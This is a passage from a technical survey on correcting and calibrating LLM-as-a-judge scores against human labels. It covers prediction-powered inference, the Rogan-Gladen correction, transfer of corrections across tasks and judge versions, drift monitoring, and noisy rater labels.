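*Proof for a judge that does better than chance.* The judge makes a mistake when it passes a bad answer or fails a good one. By assumption, there are at least as many mistakes as bad answers. Subtracting the bad answers the judge passes from both totals shows that it fails at least as many good answers as bad ones. So a failed answer is good with probability at least 1/2, and a passed answer is good with probability at most 1. The slope from regressing Y on S is the second probability minus the first, so it is at most 1/2. The slope from regressing S on Y is J, which is at most 1. The product of the two slopes is ρ², so ρ² ≤ 1/2.

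Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and the judge agrees with the reference 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge fails all the bad answers and an equal number of good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. In the worst case, the judge passes everything, which still gives 90% agreement but saves no labels.

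In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain from pass/fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain a little, to slightly more than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was 5 points less accurate.

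The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so a better judge won't raise it if the models improve at the same rate. The saving can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Sampling separately from different types of question can also help, but in their tests this rarely gained more than a factor of two over labels sampled in the same way.

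More recent results are consistent with modest savings in labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrected a judge that was about 13 points off on R-Judge, a safety benchmark for AI agents. The corrected 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from labels alone. Matching that width without the judge would take about 42% to 56% more labels.

### 33 judges of workplace answers

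Lyu and Thompson's audit, O\*NET-Bench, shows how inaccurate reported pass rates can be. Its tasks come from the US government's O\*NET database of occupations. Experienced workers rated 45,796 AI answers on the nine-point scale described earlier, with a pass mark of 7. The main comparison sets 33 judge configurations against 4,501 of these ratings. The configurations come from six model families and differ in their prompts, examples, fine-tuning and ways of combining verdicts.

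The workers accepted 61.1% of the answers. The judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of the same answers, with a median of 43.9%.

| Judge | Average error | Share accepted | Pairs in the workers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 points | 3.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, scoring answers together | −0.65 | 51.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, scoring answers singly | +1.21 | 89.8% | 59.6% |
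| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 50.7% |
| Word-frequency model | −0.05 | 43.5% | 64.3% |

A tie counts as half right in the last column. The word-frequency model is a simple regression on the words in each answer, trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings. It ranked the answers nearly as well as the best judge.

A judge's ranking ability was a poor guide to whether it accepted the right share of answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen that scored answers singly ranked pairs equally well, yet one accepted almost nothing and the other almost everything. Average scoring error was no guide either. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but its scores clustered near the pass mark, so the share it accepted was 17 percentage points too high. In an experiment that repeatedly split the tasks in half, choosing the judge that ranked best on one half gave an average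 error of 10.5 percentage points in the accepted share on the other half, compared with 5.8 for choosing the judge with the most accurate share.

On tasks left out of the fit, isotonic recalibration reduced the average error in the ratings to at most 0.003 points for all 32 judges with nearly complete scores. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Part of the unexplained variance is disagreement among workers, since each answer had only one rating.

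Correcting the average rating did not correct the share of answers accepted. When Lyu and Thompson counted the answers with a corrected score at or above the pass mark of 7, the median error was still 10.7 points, and the largest was 39.6. Regression narrows the spread of scores, and the workers' average rating was 6.97, so most corrected scores lay close to the pass mark. If workers would accept 60% of the answers with a corrected score of 6.9, for example, a pass mark of 7 would still reject all of them.

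The solution is to calibrate the quantity the evaluation reports. This means replacing each rating with 1 if it is at least 7 and 0 otherwise, fitting the isotonic curve to these labels, and averaging the resulting probabilities. An answer with a 60% chance of acceptance then adds 0.6 to the count instead of 0. This reduced the error in the accepted share to at most 0.1 points for every judge.

Giving every answer the same score, the share accepted in the other labelled tasks, worked just as well and brought the error close to zero without a judge. The labels alone were therefore enough to correct the overall share, so getting that share right after recalibration is not evidence that a judge is informative. But a constant score can't be used to identify acceptable answers or to detect that a new model is better than the old ones. To show that a judge is informative, a developer has to test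 it on one of these two uses, or show that it gives a narrower interval than the labels alone.

The judges in O\*NET-Bench barely passed the last test, because their scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in the labels. At that level, the best possible linear correction narrows an interval by 4.3%, so 100 labels with the correction give the same precision as 109 without it. When Lyu and Thompson labelled between 5% and 50% of the tasks, weighted corrections using the raw scores had effects on the standard error ranging from a 4% decrease to a 2% increase. Recalibrating the scores first made the intervals 2% to 12% wider than those from labels alone.

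### Using judges only to compare answers

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that evaluations should report win rates instead of unreliable scores, because a judge is better at picking the better of two answers than at placing either on a scale. A win rate of 65% has a clear meaning, doesn't change if the judge's scale shifts, and helps with the common decision of whether to replace one model with another. The method still needs labelled pairs to fit a curve that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. It then averages these probabilities.

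Sood supports this position with data from Landesberg and Narayan's project, in which GPT-4.1-nano is the judge and GPT-5 supplies the reference scores. Across 480 answers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Yet when the judge gave two answers different scores, its ranking matched the reference 73.6% of the time, and 84.6% of the time when both answers were to the same prompt.

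These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The 73.6% leaves out ties. With ties counted as half right, the judge ordered 64.1% of pairs correctly. If scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would imply 63%, so the two results indicate about the same skill. The 84.6% comes from only the 26 pairs left after excluding the 47% that the judge tied. In 18 of the 26, one answer came from a model instructed to be unhelpful, and the judge got all of those right. It got four of the other eight right, no better than guessing.

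Comparisons also can't produce a pass rate, however accurate they are. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a quality u and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to

σ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

Adding 4 to every u leaves all these probabilities unchanged but can move every answer from below the pass mark to above it. In the earlier example of five case summaries, the worker and the judge agree on every comparison, but the worker passes three and the judge passes none. Lyu and Thompson make the same point about Bradley-Terry scores, and Sood accepts that absolute safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations need more than win rates.

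Scoring answers side by side can make averages less accurate. In O\*NET-Bench, switching the fine-tuned Qwen from single answers to groups of about five, with examples in the prompt, raised its correlation with individual ratings from 0.21 to 0.26 but lowered its correlation with the workers' averages for whole occupations from 0.25 to 0.09. Both changes recurred on new tasks and workers. The scores now depended mostly on an answer's rank within its group, which is weak evidence of whether the whole group is good. The fall was clear only for two versions of one fine-tuned model, and the workers' occupation averages were themselves unreliable.

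A developer can estimate a pass rate from comparisons by including an anchor, such as an answer to each task that people have rated as just good enough. The estimate is the share of answers that match or beat the anchor. But people have to choose an anchor for every task. The judge's mistakes in comparing answers with the anchor also bias the estimate in the same way as mistaken pass/fail verdicts, so it still needs labels and a correction.

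## Whether a correction survives new tasks, new models and new judge versions

Labels are expensive, so a developer will usually want to reuse a correction on next month's answers, another model's answers or a different task. Prediction-powered inference doesn't rely on an old correction if people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Reusing old labels is riskier because the correction depends on some property of the judge's errors staying the same. That property is different for recalibration maps and the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

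### Two assumptions that conflict

A recalibration map reuses P(reference | judge), the chance that an answer is good given the judge's verdict, while the Rogan-Gladen correction reuses P(judge | reference), the chance that the judge passes an answer given whether it is good or bad.

Take the earlier judge, which passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, and suppose half the answers in the calibration set are good. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passes 45 good and 15 bad ones and fails 5 good and 35 bad ones. The map therefore gives 45/60 = 0.75 to a passed answer and 5/40 = 0.125 to a failed one. If the judge then passes 42% of a new model's answers, the estimates of the true pass rate are

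- Map: 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 38.75%
- Rogan-Gladen: (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 20%

Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives a third answer, 32%, and its tuned version, PPI++, agrees with the map.

If the judge passes some but not all bad answers and fails some but not all good ones, both assumptions can hold only if its pass rate stays the same.

*Proof.* By Bayes' rule,

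P(good) / P(bad) = [P(good | pass) / P(bad | pass)] × [P(pass | bad) / P(pass | good)].

The two assumptions fix the first and second brackets respectively, so together they fix the true pass rate. The judge's pass rate depends only on the true pass rate and the judge's error rates, so it can't change either.

A change in the judge's pass rate beyond chance therefore shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one. The map's estimate then moves ρ² times as far as Rogan-Gladen's, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels in the calibration set. Here ρ² is 0.375, and from the original 50%, the map's estimate falls by 11.25 points and Rogan-Gladen's by 30.

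New human labels can show whether the map or Rogan-Gladen is right. If the map is right, 75% of the newly passed answers are good, and people checking 30 of them would find about 22 good ones. If Rogan-Gladen is right, only 43% are good, and people would find about 13.

Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen's assumption is reasonable because the same judge, with the same prompt, scores both the old and the new answers. In their simulations, the map and prediction-powered inference became biased when the calibration set had a different share of good answers from the test set, while Rogan-Gladen did not. Landesberg and Narayan found the same with 9,999 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They varied the share of votes for the first answer in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the test set stayed near 51%. The map's error ranged from −14 to +14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average error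 stayed below 1 point. But choosing calibration examples by their labels guarantees the assumption, because it keeps P(judge | reference) fixed, so these tests show how much the assumption helps when it is true without showing how often it is true.

A correction often fails when the new answers come from a different model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 answer-writing models and found that judges missed more of the mistakes of strong models. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones can carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers difficult mathematics, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude's errors more easily than errors by the other two models, which are stronger. The judges' treatment of correct steps also varied by model, with Gemini accepting 93% of those in its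 own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's. Fiedler therefore allows Rogan-Gladen error rates to be reused across models only if the judge treats all the models alike.

The next table shows how this could affect a comparison. The corrections still use the original specificity of 70%, but the judge rejects 50% of a strong model's bad answers and 85% of a weak model's.

| Model | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Rogan-Gladen | Map |
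|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 82% | 87% | 64% |
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 0% | 31% |

Rogan-Gladen exaggerates the gap between the models, at 87 points instead of 60, and the map shrinks it to 33.

### 1,176 transfers between tasks

Afrin and Shihab used the 13 judges and eight tasks described earlier to test how well a map fitted on one task works on another. The tasks include school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. They fitted each map on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another. The other 16 answers from the new task supplied a small set of local labels. The eight tasks form 56 ordered pairs, so 13 judges give 728 transfers. Repeating the test for eight of the judges with answers from a second model adds 448.

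These are the results for the main group of eight small judges.

| Correction | Source of the labels | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
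| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

The paper's main comparison is between Platt scaling fitted on another task, which did harm in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling fitted on local labels, which did harm in 9%. The two differ in both method and labels. Temperature scaling without local labels did harm in 13% of cases, so much of the improvement comes from the method.

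Temperature scaling may have done well here because it pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5, which is fairly safe on any task. The best results in the table are about the same as the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 0.5, so for these weak judges the correction may have worked mostly by removing the influence of their scores.

The case for local labels is clearer with better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made results worse in 55% of transfers and raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317. Fitting it on 16 local labels lowered the score to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling with labels from another task raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while using local labels lowered it to 0.180.

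The difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers was a poor predictor of which transfers would fail. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 with the second answer-writing model. The paper illustrates why with a calibrated judge that gives half the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, so 50% are correct. On a new task with the same scores, the answers at 0.25 might be correct 75% of the time and those at 0.75 only 25% of the time. The share of correct answers is still 50%, but every score is now off by 0.5. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 local labels was a better predictor with both answer-writing models.

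Importance weighting tries to do without local labels. It gives more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones:

average loss on the new task = average of w(x) × loss on the old task,

where w(x) is how much more common input x is on the new task. This is exact if inputs of the same kind are equally likely to be correct on both tasks and every kind of input on the new task also occurs on the old one. The method worked on artificial data designed to meet these conditions, where it reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks it changed nothing. A simple classifier could almost always tell from the wording which task a question came from, so no old question resembled the new ones closely enough to deserve extra weight. The weights came out nearly equal, and the result was the same as for ordinary Platt scaling.

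Afrin and Shihab also tried a correction that, like Rogan-Gladen, assumes the judge treats correct answers the same way on both tasks, and likewise incorrect answers. This correction made 49% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score by 0.023. Neither this assumption nor its rival was reliable across these tasks.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or a further assumption. If all the new answers look alike and receive the same score, the unlabelled data are identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Any method must therefore give the same corrected score in both cases, and that score will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one case.

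The audit's exact percentages deserve less weight than this argument. Each transfer has only 24 test answers, and the 1,176 transfers reuse the same small sets of questions. Two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the answers, and most of the judges were small too. Automatic checks, such as running code or matching text, produced the labels, and a small language model decided some borderline cases. The audit therefore doesn't show how well maps to human ratings transfer.

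### Causal Judge Evaluation and its residual test

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, uses one policy's answers to fit a map from judge scores to reference scores, then uses a few labels from each new policy to test whether the map still works. They tried it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 provided the reference scores, from 0 to 1, which cost about 16 times as much as scores from the judge, GPT-4.1-nano.

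The map has two stages:

1. Fit a smooth function of the judge's score and the answer's length to the reference scores.
2. Rank the answers by this function and fit an isotonic curve from their ranks to the reference scores.

Recalibrating on the judge's score alone reduced the typical error in a policy's average from 0.083 to 0.022, averaged over many sample sizes and label budgets. Adding length raised the error slightly to 0.026 but increased the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. The raw scores already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, so recalibration improved the estimated averages far more than the rankings.

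The test uses the average residual, as prediction-powered inference does, but calculates it from the corrected score instead of the raw one. For a new policy, this residual equals the true average minus the estimated one. The developer labels a random sample of the new policy's answers (Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200) and checks whether the average residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The map passed for the copy, the larger model and the changed prompt. It failed for the unhelpful policy, whose average residual was −0.31, meaning that the map overrated the policy by 31 points on a 100-point scale.

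After a failure, the developer can fit a new map on the policy's own labels or decline to report the policy's average. The developer can also add the average residual to the estimate, but this corrects only the average and can leave large errors on individual answers.

An unhelpful policy is easier to catch than a small bias. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.08 with 50 labels, or 0.04 with 200. A map could easily pass and still be wrong by 0.02, enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. It could also overrate one kind of answer and underrate another, with an average residual of zero. To catch this, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately in each tenth of the score range.

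The test did find a smaller problem in a separate programming experiment, where the reference was whether the code passed its tests. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the average residual was −0.065, probably because it favors its own work. A map fitted on another model's code can't correct that preference.

Even when the map carries over, the interval around a corrected average has to include the uncertainty in the map. These are the shares of 95% intervals that contained the true average:

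| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Corrected scores, with the map treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Jackknife: refit the map with some labels left out | 70–89% |
| Bootstrap: refit the map on resampled data and add the average residual | 93–99% |

With 1,000 answers and 50 labels, uncertainty about the map made up about 90% of the variance, so more judge scores would have helped very little. The coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, so they describe cases where the map carries over.

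The main experiment used GPT-5 as the reference, so it tested how well a cheap model can predict the scores of an expensive one from the same company. The two models may share biases that people don't have, so a correction fitted to human ratings might carry over less well.

### How weather services refit after an upgrade

Weather services face a version of this problem whenever they upgrade a physical model. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) compares corrections for German wind-gust forecasts. The corrections were trained on data up to the end of 2015. The weather service made the first major update to its model in 2017, and each update made the training data less representative of the current model.

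One response in weather forecasting is to train the correction on a moving window of recent forecasts, commonly the last 20 to 40 days according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013). This also lets the correction adapt to the seasons. But after an upgrade the window still contains forecasts from the old model, and *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) notes that corrections that adapt gradually often get worse for a while.

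Reforecasts solve this problem by running the new model on past dates. Forecasters start the model from the conditions on a day years ago and compare its forecast with the weather that followed, which gives them a long training set for the new model without waiting for years of new weather. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) reports that the European weather centre and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week. These use computing time that the services could otherwise spend on running the model in finer detail. The paper proposes an alternative that needs less computing, which calculates how a change to the model shifts the average values of the predictors and adjusts the regression to match.

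Another option is to keep the old forecasts and add a predictor for the model version. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) found that this worked well with a long training period.

For an AI judge, the equivalent of a reforecast is to have the new version rescore the old calibration set. This takes much less computation than rerunning a weather model, but the developer must have kept the full prompts and answers. The developer also always needs enough new answers to check that the old ones are still representative. A two-year-old chatbot answer may contain mistakes that current models no longer make, whereas the atmosphere still behaves much as it did twenty years ago.

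### What changes when a judge's version changes

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change. The new version may score all the proposals higher or lower, rank them differently, or stop telling them apart.

In the next table, shifts and separation are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals. Extra turnover is the change in the top 30% beyond what rerunning the same version produces.

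| Upgrade | Average shift | Change in the top 30% | Extra turnover | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The results contradict the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Gemma's new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These changes partly offset each other, leaving a smaller average shift that could be due to chance.

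The Qwen and Gemma results suggest that translating the new judge's scores onto the old scale, so as to keep the old map, would work badly. Even a straight line fitted to all 220 proposals in the main comparison explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. Refitting the map on human labels doesn't require the two versions to agree. It may also benefit from the new ranking, since the newer Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better.

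Refitting the correction can't fix the new Mistral version, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score, because a correction based only on scores can't separate ties. The judge's written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The problem didn't occur on code reviews, so a developer who tested the new version only on code would have missed it.

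Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of the judge on a small set of outputs of known quality, which takes about 200 judge calls. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good outputs from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If the ranking changes more than it does between repeated runs of the same version, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

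On 48 test proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 and disagreed with it on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions, so the rule called for recalibration. The small set showed the right kind of problem but understated its size. On the larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%. An isotonic map fitted on the 48 proposals reduced that disagreement to 19%.

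A newer release isn't always a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Zhang and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. They report that the only robust gain in accuracy came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

### Noticing that a correction has gone out of date

A company that uses a judge through an online service may not know when the judge changes. If the average score of a chatbot's answers falls, the chatbot may have become worse or the judge stricter. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these explanations by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Since neither the answers nor the human ratings change, a lasting change in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge.

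Li tested whether a monitor could detect a change of judge by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 answers. On most criteria the new judge was slightly more lenient, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of 50 fixed answers rescored for every 20 new answers, the monitor detected the change in only 7% of runs. With one of 200 fixed answers rescored for every five new ones, it detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, but typically took about 500 new answers to do so.

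In another test, Li kept the same judge model but told it to grade more strictly. This lowered the overall scores of summaries by 0.23, which on a dashboard would look like a serious fall in quality. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries.

The usual alternative is to run a significance test on recent scores whenever a new one arrives. On assistant answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Li's monitor instead uses a running bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows when the gap between judge and human scores moves in the predicted direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often anyone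 checks. The monitor runs several bets at once, so it uses a higher threshold to keep the total risk at 10%. It raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams.

A fixed set can't reveal a problem caused by new kinds of answers. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in which the judge model stays the same but agrees less well with people as the conversations change. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt using human ratings of online-shopping conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. The rewritten prompts' advantage over the original shrank immediately for all 12 combinations of judge and rewriting method. In one case, on sequences that began with low-rated conversations, the rewritten prompt had 58% less error than the original before the change, 12% more just after it, and 25% less by the end, after further rewriting.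 Most combinations recovered only part of their earlier advantage.

These are changes to a prompt, but a recalibration map fitted on the old mix can fail in the same way. To detect this, a developer needs labels on a random sample of new answers, and can then repeat Landesberg and Narayan's residual test at regular intervals.

Kleinkop and colleagues also compared rewriting on a fixed schedule with rewriting whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings became too large. The more sensitive trigger reduced the error on a five-point scale from 0.59 to 0.49 for one rewriting method and from 0.53 to 0.47 for another, but it required more frequent rewriting. These gains are probably optimistic, because the experiment provided a human rating immediately after every answer. If only one answer in 50 were rated, 20 ratings would span 1,000 answers, and the judge could be wrong for a long time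 before a rewrite was triggered.

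## When the reference judgments are noisy

The corrections described so far treat the reference judgments as correct. Lee and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they assume that human raters agree or that a fixed procedure settles their differences. In practice, raters make careless mistakes, misread instructions and have different tastes. Random error in numerical ratings makes a recalibration map less precise but leaves it right on average. Random error in yes/no labels flattens the map. An error that raters share with the judge biases the map in a way that can't be detected from the data.

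### Random error in ratings

Suppose an answer deserves a rating T and a rater reports Y = T + ε, where the error ε averages zero at every judge score S. Then

E[Y | S] = E[T | S] + E[ε | S] = E[T | S],

so a regression on the noisy ratings estimates the same curve as a regression on perfect ones.

The noise does cost labels. If v is the variance of the deserved ratings among answers with the same judge score, and σ² is the variance of the noise, single ratings vary around the curve with variance v + σ². When the two parts are equal, a developer needs twice as many labels for the same precision. It is still better to rate many answers once than a few answers repeatedly. With B ratings in total and k per answer, the average rating at a given score has variance

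(v + σ²/k) / (B/k) = (kv + σ²) / B,

which is smallest when k = 1.

Noise also makes a judge look worse than it is. The share of variance a judge explains in the noisy ratings equals the share it explains in the deserved ratings times the fraction of the noisy ratings' variance that isn't noise. If half the variance in O\*NET-Bench's single ratings were noise, the corrected scores would explain up to 17% of the variance in the deserved ratings, instead of 8.5%.

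Random error does more harm in a few situations. On a nine-point scale, errors in rating an answer that deserves a 9 can only be downward, so they no longer average zero. Quantile matching copies the spread of the ratings, including the noise, so the corrected scores are spread too widely. A pass mark can also turn random error into bias. If every answer deserves a 6, the pass mark is 7, and raters score one point too high a quarter of the time, 25% of the answers appear to pass although none deserves to.

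### Flipped yes/no labels

The errors in yes/no labels can't cancel out in this way, because a mistake about a good answer always lowers its label and a mistake about a bad answer always raises it. If raters flip a share e of the labels at random, a group of answers with a true success rate π has an observed rate of

r = (1 − e)π + e(1 − π) = e + (1 − 2e)π.

With a flip rate of 0.1, true rates of 0.95 and 0.05 are observed as 0.86 and 0.14. A calibrated judge then looks overconfident, and recalibration makes its scores worse. The observed rate can't exceed 0.9 on average, however good the answers are, so a gate that requires a corrected score of 0.95 would send almost everything to a human reviewer.

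Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (r − e) / (1 − 2e).

A developer can fit the map on the noisy labels as usual and then apply this formula to the map's output. The next table shows the results for different assumed flip rates when the true rate is 0.1.

| Assumed flip rate | True rate 0.95 | True rate 0.80 | True rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
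| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves the curve too flat, and guessing too high makes it too steep. The impossible values in the last row are a warning that the guess may be too high, because if 86% of the labels in the top group are positive, the flip rate can't be much above 14%. A developer who replaces 1.01 with 1 loses that warning, and the gate will treat the answers as certain to be correct.

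The correction also magnifies sampling error. Its variance with n labels is r(1 − r) / [n(1 − 2e)²]. With a flip rate of 0.1, matching the precision of perfect raters takes 1.6 times as many labels when the true rate is 0.5, and four times as many when it is 0.95. Flips therefore increase the number of labels needed by the largest factor at the high scores where gates usually operate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to raters whose false-positive and false-negative rates differ. To correct a whole curve with it, the developer has to assume that each rate is the same at every judge score. Raters probably make more mistakes on borderline answers than on clear ones, and if so, using average error rates will overcorrect the clear cases.

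### Errors that raters and the judge share

Suppose both the raters and the judge give long answers one point too many. A long answer that deserves a 7 gets an 8 from each, so the judge looks calibrated on the reliability diagram. If long answers really did deserve an 8, the scores and ratings would be the same. No diagram, test or correction based only on those numbers can distinguish the two cases, and collecting more labels from the same raters only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

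The same limit applies to the biases that Maia Polo and colleagues measured with Bridge. The length effects they found show how much the judges and people differ in the weight they give to length, but not whether people give it the right weight. To find that out, a developer needs other evidence, such as test results, later outcomes, or an experiment in which raters see the same answer with and without padding.

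Shared errors also make a judge look more accurate. Suppose the raters and two judges each mislabel 10% of answers. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters agrees with them 100% of the time, while one that makes its mistakes independently agrees with them only 82% of the time.

### Disagreement without a right answer

Some disagreement between raters isn't error. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to propose a general definition of calibration for this case. Its test data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

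An ideal forecaster would always state the exact share of people who choose each label, such as 60% for "follows". But developers usually check forecasts against the majority's label, so every 60% forecast of "follows" counts as correct and the ideal forecaster looks badly underconfident. On the ChaosNLI data, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier.

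Recalibrating to the majority label can improve ECE without bringing the forecasts much closer to people's views. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its forecasts and the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Temperature scaling produced fewer very large errors but also fewer near-perfect matches.

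A developer can avoid this problem by using individual ratings as labels instead of the majority vote. The ideal forecaster is then calibrated, because when it gives a verdict a 60% chance, 60% of individual ratings give that verdict. But calibration still holds only on average, so errors on different answers can cancel out, just as errors on different tasks can.

The Brier score helps here. If a share π of people accept an answer and the corrected score is q, the expected squared error against one randomly chosen person's label is

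E[(q − Y)²] = (q − π)² + π(1 − π).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so one rating per answer is enough to compare two maps. Estimating that term takes two ratings per answer. Two raters disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is twice that term, so if pairs of raters disagree on 20% of answers, the term averages 0.10. No judge can then achieve an expected Brier score below 0.10 against individual ratings.

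Recalibrating to the distribution of human answers has had modest results so far. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each, and compared the answers with those of three to five people. It then fitted an isotonic curve for each of 28 emotion categories. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1.

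| Model | Before | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.471 |

The curves reduced the gap by 12% to 14% for three models and slightly increased it for Qwen. A small RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data achieved 0.299 without recalibration. The results were weak partly because the models' uncertainty was a poor guide to which comments people would disagree about, with rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.24 between the models' uncertainty and people's disagreement. The divergences also overstate the models' errors somewhat, since three to five people give only a rough estimate of what everyone would say.

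Asking a newer model to predict the human distribution directly doesn't solve the problem either. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6-terra on ChaosNLI. The model's errors were about three times as large as the difference between two groups of 50 people, although its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Each prediction was worth about as much as five human labels.

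Lail used this result to decide which items people should label next. More labels can reduce the judge's uncertainty about people's views, but not the disagreement between people. When Lail sent a tenth of the items for labelling, choosing those where the estimate of people's views was least certain removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty, which includes disagreement, removed 8.2. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, almost as much as the best method, so a developer can start with that.

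### When one person would accept several labels

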